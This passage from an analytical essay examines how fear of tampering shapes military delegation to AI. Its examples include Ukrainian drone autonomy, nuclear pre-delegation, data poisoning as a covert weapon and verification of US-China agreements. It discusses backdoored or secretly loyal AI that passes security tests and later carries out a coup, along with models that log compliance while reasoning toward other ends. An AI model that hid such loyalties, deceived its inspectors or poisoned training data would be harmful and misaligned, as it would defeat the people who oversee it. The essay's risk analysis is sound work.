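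The Pentagon also did not respond by giving AI less authority. It was demanding permission for more uses, including fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic, which wanted restraint, lost the work. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons over ordinary reliability, and did not claim that an enemy might tamper with Claude. The dispute may have had little practical effect on delegation, though, because Lin's order does not mention any weapon that Anthropic's terms had delayed.

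Claude was hard to remove because contractors had built it into their own products, and some had used it to produce work they delivered to the government. Trade associations told Lin that their members' workflows were in disarray, that some members would have to re-engineer their products, and that nobody had given them clear rules for work Claude had helped produce. In the D.C. Circuit, Katsas accepted a complete ban partly because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty.

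The courts complicated the removal further. Lin suspended the first designation and the wider bans on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation, saying that judges should not manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active conflict. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration had by then told Lin's court that it had withdrawn the labels and taken steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers argued in the California case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

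The original 180 days would have ended in early September. An army that found a real backdoor in a widely used model could face the same problem in much worse circumstances. It might have to choose between fighting for months with a model it knew an enemy had altered and switching off every product that contained it. Having eight approved vendors makes a substitute easier to find, but someone still has to fit it into each product and test the result.

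The ban may also make suppliers less candid. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly discussing how the technology could go wrong. If suppliers conclude that they can lose their military business by admitting a model's limits, they may tell the Pentagon less about those limits, and perhaps less about any tampering their own staff suspect.

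## Could fear of compromise lead to more autonomy instead of less?

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon distrusted a supplier but still wanted AI to do more. Fear of compromise can even be a reason to delegate, if a government doubts its own people or the communications between them. Jamming, surprise attacks, disloyal officers and foreign suppliers have all given states such reasons.

### Jamming in Ukraine

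Pilots in Ukraine steer most small attack drones using video from the drones' cameras. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, so a jammer near the target can break the connection just before impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Russia and Ukraine have both worked since at least mid-2023 on drones that can recognise a target and follow it, and Ukraine did so largely because its drones kept losing their signal.

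The usual remedy is terminal guidance, which the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes. While the video link holds, the pilot clicks on a target on the screen, such as a bunker or a soldier. The drone then flies into it even if jamming cuts the link. Because a person has chosen the target, the machine decides only how to steer and whether its camera is still following the same object. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow. Newer software from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law can keep track of it.

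CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025, reports that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones could take one or two. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's success rate had risen from 20% to 80% with the company's modules, which cost about $70 each. In early 2026 the company still advertised up to a fourfold improvement.

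The true gain may be smaller, because Azhnyuk sells the modules and CSIS relied on interviews with manufacturers and military officials. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces often expect a drone to land only within a reasonable distance of the target. The starting figure is uncertain too. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who said in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30% and 50%.

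Even so, a gain of this size can outweigh a lot of doubt. Suppose a manually flown drone hits 15% of the time and a guided one 75%. If a compromised drone simply missed, guided drones would do better on average as long as the chance of compromise was below 80%. If it instead destroyed something of equal value on its own side, the limit would be about 34%. With a manual hit rate of 40%, that limit would be 20%. (An enemy who could turn a whole fleet at once would bring all these figures down.)

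Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports that AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry says that some long-range drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026).

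A few drones now choose the final target themselves. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators told the *New York Times* that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick its own target there, such as a propane tank, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). It failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The investigators said that these drones had no antennas for contact with an operator. This meant that there was no control link to jam or take over, but also that the operator could not call the drone off.

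Ukraine is testing similar systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten Ukrainian drones cut their own links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, then found and killed Russian soldiers. Ukraine has not confirmed this and officially does not field such weapons.

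However, an army can respond to jamming by protecting the link instead of giving up human control. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can steer until impact. According to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026), these make up 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's. Better receivers can also help. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit modernised satellite navigation for the improved accuracy. This does not require handing decisions to the weapon, because a bomb that flies to fixed coordinates does not choose its target.

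Ukraine also has reasons for autonomy that have little to do with jamming. Russia has roughly three times as many people to draw on, and CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in as little as half an hour. Jamming may therefore better explain why Ukraine adopted terminal guidance so quickly than why it wants to automate other tasks.

On-board AI gives an enemy something else to attack. Ukrainian developers train small models partly on images from social media and often build on open-source software, so Russia could try to poison either. The developers encrypt the finished software to make it hard to copy. The Russians had not encrypted the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone, so Ukrainian experts could see what kinds of target it had been trained to attack, which could help Ukraine design decoys.

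### Eisenhower's advance orders

A government can also lose contact with its forces if an attack kills its leaders or destroys its communications. In 1950 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American nuclear bomber force, argued that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. President Dwight Eisenhower authorised pre-delegation in May 1957 for cases where there was clearly no time for the president to decide.

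As Feaver and Geers describe it, if an attack came and the authorised commanders could not wait for the president, they would decide whether the circumstances matched his written instructions and, if so, order a strike. The president could take back control once communications returned, though this would have been difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

Eisenhower accepted the policy reluctantly. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and told his defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to make sure every commander understood them the same way. The case for pre-delegation was strongest for nuclear-armed air defence missiles, which had to be used quickly and would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. But pre-delegation spread to offensive weapons. By 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was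 dead or missing. That October, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan to allow a response against only one of the two countries and to rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

Pre-delegation was cheap, while protecting communications against every possible attack would have been unaffordable. But it required trusting the commanders. LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the pre-delegated powers in 1976, and it has not said whether any remain.

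### Perimeter

The Soviet Union had the same fear, and in the 1980s it built Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on it, described it to the magazine *Wired* in 2009. In his account, it worked as follows:

1. A senior official switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for the shaking, radiation and air pressure that nuclear explosions would cause on Soviet soil.
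3. If they found these signs, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and no more signs of attack followed, it assumed that someone was alive to give orders and shut itself down.
4. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If those officers decided to retaliate, they launched command rockets, which flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

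Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the version he considers most common, the system itself alerted the General Staff and waited for an answer before passing authority to local commanders. Some former Soviet officials have described a fully automatic design. The journalist David Hoffman, in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, wrote that the Soviet Union considered one but left the final decision to the officers in the bunker.

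The usual explanation is that a machine acting alone might have started a nuclear war by mistake. This fear of error is not evidence that the Soviet Union also feared American tampering. Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of launching at once.

If Yarynich and Hoffman are right, both superpowers responded to the fear of being cut off by giving more authority to people. The United States gave it to senior generals, and the Soviet Union gave it to a few officers in a bunker, although a machine decided when those officers would take over. Neither case shows a government giving a machine the launch decision itself, which some war-game teams proposed. A state that is confident in its second strike has even less reason to give a machine that decision.

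An attacker could also exploit a system that treats silence as a sign that the leaders are dead. Someone who cut Perimeter's links and faked its sensor readings might have made it register a false nuclear attack, and then only the duty officers could have prevented a launch. An AI system in their place might handle unforeseen situations better than written instructions could, but it would also have to recognise this kind of deception.

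### Rulers who distrust their officers

Some officers turn against their government without any help from an enemy. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary group Wagner seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and marched towards Moscow before its leader called off the mutiny. A ruler who fears a similar mutiny might prefer machines to human officers.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A ruler could make sufficiently advanced AI personally loyal and would then need far fewer soldiers and officials. In one scenario, as tension with a rival state rises, the head of state presses the army to deploy robots quickly and insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority, so the robots sometimes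 carry out illegal orders.

The earlier calculation supports this logic up to a point. When the chance that an enemy had penetrated human command was 1%, a state could accept a 2% chance of compromise in an AI system for theatre command. A ruler who put the chance of disloyalty at 5% could accept about a 6% chance of compromise in the AI system.

But the machine could be secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. A chief executive who had replaced employees with obedient AI could order it to build a secret loyalty into its successors, and eventually into military robots. Those robots could pass their security tests and then carry out a coup. Researchers have so far built only much narrower loyalties into small models. A ruler would struggle to detect a broader one, especially if the company was technically far ahead of the government's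 inspectors.

Using one model for everything also concentrates the risk. Suppose a ruler has 20 regiments, each with a 5% chance of a disloyal commander, and a coup needs five regiments. If the commanders act independently, the chance that at least five are disloyal is about one in 400. If a single model runs all 20 regiments and has a 5% chance of a secret loyalty, the chance of losing the whole army is one in 20. Officers conspire, so the real difference would be smaller. But rulers can guard against conspiracy by keeping rival forces that watch one another, and copies of the same model could not act as rivals in this way.

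After the Wagner mutiny in 2023, Russia announced heavy weapons for its National Guard, which answers directly to the president. Russia chose to strengthen another group of people, but no machine could have replaced them then. The argument about rulers is still mostly a forecast. Forethought's scenarios require AI far more capable than anything that existed when it published them in April 2025. No government has said that it is replacing soldiers with machines because the machines are more loyal, though a ruler with this motive would be unlikely to say so.

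### Building AI at home

A government that distrusts foreign AI can build its own, and may then delegate more decisions to it than it would to a foreign model. For example, it might put the chance of compromise at 5% for a foreign model but only 0.5% for a domestic one. If it accepted a risk of up to about 1% for theatre command, it would reject the foreign model and delegate to its own, even if its confidence in its own engineers was misplaced.

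China's army has moved some of its work to domestic AI, but this does not show that it now delegates more. Growth is clearer in Ukraine. StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* reports that drone production there rose from 1.5 million in 2024 to nearly five million in 2025, even though China stopped sending components that year. It also reports that at least 70% of Ukrainian drones are now built entirely in Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with the country's continuing reliance on imported parts. But Ukraine was responding to lost supply and enormous wartime demand, and fear of tampering probably played little part.

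A state that wants autonomy quickly may use foreign parts rather than wait for its own industry. Like Russia's V2U, the Zaporizhzhia drone relied on Nvidia hardware. Its computer was a Jetson Orin, a small civilian device that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it does not sell the device in Russia but cannot control resale. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding another in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Even domestic systems can contain foreign software. The Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on open-source programs such as YOLOv8.

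*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a division of roles between states and commercial suppliers, prompted partly by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The state would own the software that assigns tasks to AI models, checks their output, keeps records and controls approval. Suppliers would provide the models, any of which the state could replace. This could speed adoption, because an army would no longer depend on one company's goodwill. But in this design a model's output can never trigger an attack by itself, so it would spread decision support more than delegation. Replacing a model also helps against a backdoor only if someone suspects there is one. The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu do not test whether it would speed adoption.

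### Which doubt matters more

Doubt about a machine is most likely to make states hold back from autonomy when people can still do the job and stay in contact. Doubt about people or communications encourages autonomy if the machine seems more trustworthy than they are. States will often choose autonomy for a small drone under heavy jamming, because the gain is large and the possible loss is limited. A government is likely to consider automating nuclear launch only if it fears a first strike or distrusts its own generals.

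Combat also reinforces the fear of jamming more often than the fear of hidden compromise. Ukrainian pilots see jamming defeat their drones all the time, but a backdoor may give no sign until the enemy uses it. Everyday experience therefore gives commanders many more reasons to automate than to hold back. One proven case of sabotage could change that quickly, at least for the type of system involved.

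A single intrusion can raise both doubts. If an intruder has been inside a military network, the orders sent over it may be false, and the software that would replace them may have been tampered with. Moving decisions to AI helps only if the intruder could not reach the AI. A commander who cannot tell whether the AI is safe might do better with couriers, fixed instructions or simple equipment that was never connected to the network.

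A state that wants its rival to keep people in charge therefore has a reason not to attack the rival's communications. That restraint is hard to maintain in war, because jamming helps immediately, while the more autonomous weapons it encourages may not appear for months.

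## Would better integrity checks remove the restraint or make agreed limits possible?

A state that fears tampering can improve its inspections, but if that fear helps keep people in charge of war decisions, better inspections would weaken the restraint. In the earlier calculation, a theatre command system that had passed inspection still had a 1.2% chance of being compromised, slightly more than the 1% a state could accept. Suppose a better inspection catches 95% of compromised systems instead of 80%, and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones instead of 10%. The chance then falls to about 0.3%, and the state should delegate.

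Whether this is an improvement depends on where the military gain comes from. If the software makes an army better at its job whatever its rival does, the state gains about 7 on average. If the software only gives an advantage over the rival, and the rival then delegates too, each ends up about 3 worse off than under the old inspection, when both would have held back.

### The case for better checks

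Armed forces already rely heavily on AI that nobody can fully check. American forces used such AI to help strike 13,000 targets in Iran while Pentagon officials were treating security tests as obstacles. When doubts about AI aren't holding a military back, better checks won't make it less restrained, and they may find a backdoor before an enemy uses it.

A missed backdoor could lose a war, and *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) explains how one could also start a war or make it nuclear. Compromised surveillance software that feeds nuclear warning systems might make leaders believe an attack is coming. An enemy might also cause failures that spread through connected conventional forces, until a state with no other way to restore deterrence considers a limited nuclear strike. Both could happen even if people keep control of the launch decision,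 so states would still need integrity checks.

Banerjee and Aarne describe four kinds of defence: securing the computers on which developers build AI, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and "AI control". They consider all four underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay for enough research on their own. They want the US government to write voluntary security standards, fund research programmes and set up a centre where developers and security agencies can share warnings.

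AI control methods are designed to detect and block harmful actions by a running model that may be compromised. They reduce the loss L, whereas inspection reduces the chance p, but they can still encourage delegation. If monitoring halved the loss from compromised theatre software, a state could accept a nearly 2% chance of compromise instead of 1%, and so would use the system with a 1.2% chance of compromise.

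### How checks could speed delegation

Horowitz notes that the difficulty of validating AI slows its adoption by the US military. If so, better validation should speed adoption, probably most of all in the technical parts of nuclear command.

A check can also increase confidence more than it reduces risk. Suppose officials believe the better inspection catches 95% of compromised systems, but it catches only 60% of those compromised by a capable attacker. They think a system that has passed has a 0.3% chance of being compromised, when the true figure is about 2.2%. They expect to gain 7 by delegating, but on average they lose 12. They would not have delegated if the inspection had been worse and nobody had trusted it.

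Nuclear weapons offer a loose precedent. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe to prevent unauthorized use. The number of weapons there grew from roughly 3,000 in 1960 to about 7,000 later in the decade. Much of that growth was planned earlier, so it isn't evidence that the locks caused the increase, but they may have made it easier to accept.

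### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from comparing programmes that receive a new inspection tool with similar programmes that do not. If commanders soon let only the systems with the tool act with less human approval, the checks are speeding delegation. If both groups of systems gain authority equally fast, doubts about hidden compromise were not holding delegation back. Records of why officials delayed a system would also help, especially if certification was the only step left.

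The case for integrity checks also depends on what inspectors find. If good tools uncovered several backdoors in fielded systems, the case for using the tools would be overwhelming, even if they encouraged some delegation. Finding nothing after years of searching would settle much less, because the tools might still be missing the best-hidden backdoors.

Armed forces' conduct in 2026 suggests that the effect of better integrity checks would depend on the system. Doubts about integrity did little to slow AI targeting, so better checks there would mostly reduce a risk that commanders already take. In nuclear command, better checks could remove an obstacle to delegation.

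### Poisoning a rival's data on purpose

A state could also try to make its rival's doubts worse. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes this in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). He wants the United States to poison the data that China, Russia and other adversaries use to train military AI, so that their drones might, for example, misidentify American vehicles. He also hopes that distrust of targeting software might force adversaries back to slower human decisions, which would restrain only their side.

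Conti bases his legal case on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers intelligence activities. It defines covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the American role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding, and Congress must be notified. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition and could take place in peacetime, led by an intelligence agency with technical help from the Pentagon. He cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for such cooperation.

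The law of armed conflict does not bind such an operation in peacetime, but Conti would apply its principles as policy. Planners would poison only military systems, seek a concrete military advantage and avoid excessive harm to civilians.

This mainly settles who in Washington could approve the operation. It leaves open whether poisoning would break the international rule against intervening in another state's affairs, which Conti does not discuss. Proportionality would also be hard to judge, because the poisoner has to estimate the harm years before it happens and has no control over what the owner later connects to the model. Conti's remedy is a trigger that works only in clearly defined military situations, but making one that precise may be difficult.

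He thinks placing an agent in a foreign laboratory, contractor or data repository would be the most effective method. He sees an opportunity because more than 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for AI doctorates stay after graduating. But if Washington treated these researchers as possible agents, both China and their American employers would have reason to distrust them.

Poisoning public data would be easier, but the poisoned data could spread much further. The Chinese army and its researchers have used DeepSeek and Llama, and poisoned data that reached them through such models could also reach companies and hospitals, some of them possibly American. Conti acknowledges that the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He expects adversaries to poison American systems, and warns that these adversaries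 could blame the United States if a corrupted system killed civilians.

The rival might also delegate anyway. Conti accepts this and counts the resulting delays and misfires as a benefit, since the rival would fight less well. In a crisis between nuclear powers, though, a misfire could start the kind of escalation that Saltini describes. The United States could not warn the rival about the fault without admitting to causing it.

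Suppose the poisoner gains 10 if the rival goes back to human decisions. If the rival keeps the faulty machine, there is a 2% chance that it starts a war in which the poisoner loses 1,000. Leaving aside any advantage in battle, the poisoner comes out ahead on average only if the rival goes back to human decisions more than two-thirds of the time. That seems unlikely, because states that suspected tampering in the past rarely withdrew a system they could not easily replace. Conti notes that China and Russia are already developing ways to validate their data and detect anomalies, and discovering an attack would give them more reason to do so.

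### Whether shared doubt can support a promise

Doubts that both sides already have may be more useful than doubts that one side creates. In the earlier example of two rivals, a promise can help both settle on restraint if each thinks the chance of hidden compromise is above about 1%, because neither then gains by breaking it. Below that level, they also need a way to catch cheating. Better integrity checks could push their estimates below 1%, so that a promise alone would no longer be enough.

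The promises so far have been brief. In November 2024, according to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covered only that decision, so either side could still use AI for warning or for choosing targets. The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 had gone further, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Horowitz lists France, China, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions.

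President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first limit would apply to a drone that picks its own target, while the second would probably allow such a drone.

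The public source for this agreement is Bessent's interview. Xinhua's Chinese account, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. A promise this vague can still influence what each side expects, but the two governments could later disagree about what they agreed to.

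### A channel for AI incidents

China and the United States had put a little more in writing at their September summit in Washington, where they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the previous official AI dialogue was in May 2024.

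*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". EconoTimes (2026) adds, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list calls it AI.

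A channel for states to report AI incidents to each other may not be much use for suspected tampering. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the newsletter logogram, proposes a voluntary channel limited to shared dangers such as malfunctions and misuse by non-state groups. Governments would handle clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. But when a weapon behaves unexpectedly, its owner may not know for weeks whether the cause was a fault or a backdoor. An owner that suspects the other country has a good reason not to call, because the call would reveal that it had found something.

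The channel could be more useful to a state whose own system has done harm. If Chinese air-defence software shot down an American drone by mistake, Beijing could say at once that it had not ordered the attack. Washington would be more likely to believe this if the two sides already talked regularly. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take existing military talks on maritime safety as a model, and say such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

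### The Political Declaration and a ban on hacking

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It asks governments to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that don't behave as intended. Horowitz says that 60 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version left this out. Governments that followed the declaration would check their own systems more carefully, but they would not have to show anyone the results.

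Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has proposed that states refrain from hacking one another's nuclear command systems. This would address the source of the fear rather than limit what states may delegate. A state confident that its launch orders would get through would have less reason to automate retaliation. But access gained for spying on a network may also allow sabotage, so a useful ban would have to cover both. Governments are reluctant to give up spying, particularly on a weaker nuclear state whose missiles they hope to disable in a war.

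An agreement on a different kind of hacking suggests how hard it would be to verify limits on hacking nuclear command networks. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms reported fewer Chinese intrusions at first, but by 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the agreement. Those firms could watch many companies' networks, but no outsider can watch a nuclear command network.

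| Promise or proposal | What a rival could verify | Would verification expose weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Published doctrine, and perhaps that people staff the command posts | Yes, inspectors could learn how launch orders travel |
| Humans involved in military decisions (2026) | Almost nothing | Yes, approval records would show how an army chooses targets |
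| Incident channel | Whether the other side answers, but not whether its explanation is true | Somewhat, since each report describes a fault |
| Political Declaration | Whether a government publishes the policies it promised | Very little, because there are no inspections |
| No hacking of nuclear command | Only intrusions that the victim finds | Yes, evidence of an intrusion shows what the victim can detect |

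### Inspecting without giving away the weakness

Older arms control treaties often relied on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors checked compliance with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

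Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, say that no comparable measurement can show whether an advanced AI model will escalate a war. A model might produce convincing records of following procedure while reasoning towards something else. They compare the problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system because private companies do much of the research, many countries have the skills, and most of the technology also has civilian uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

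Inspection would also help a rival attack, because studying a targeting model's weights would give it a much better chance of finding inputs that fool the model. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments negotiate which parts to share, such as code, training data or logs. A state could reveal less by giving inspectors only a checksum of its software, but they could then check only whether a weapon still runs the same file and couldn't tell what the file does.

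Fujimoto and Benz also propose monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this. The Russian drone programmed to pick its own target in Zaporizhzhia ran on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, so a limit on computing power would probably miss weapons like it.

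Some people think each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control, even if it doesn't trust those people. This limit is about who may give an order, so inspectors could check part of it without examining the AI model. For nuclear launch, a government might show inspectors that the final step needs a person to turn a key in a circuit that no software can close. The government could still rewire the circuit after they left, but that would take work at every site, and inspectors might discover it on a later visit. With drones, by contrast, one software update could remove the need for human approval from thousands of weapons overnight.
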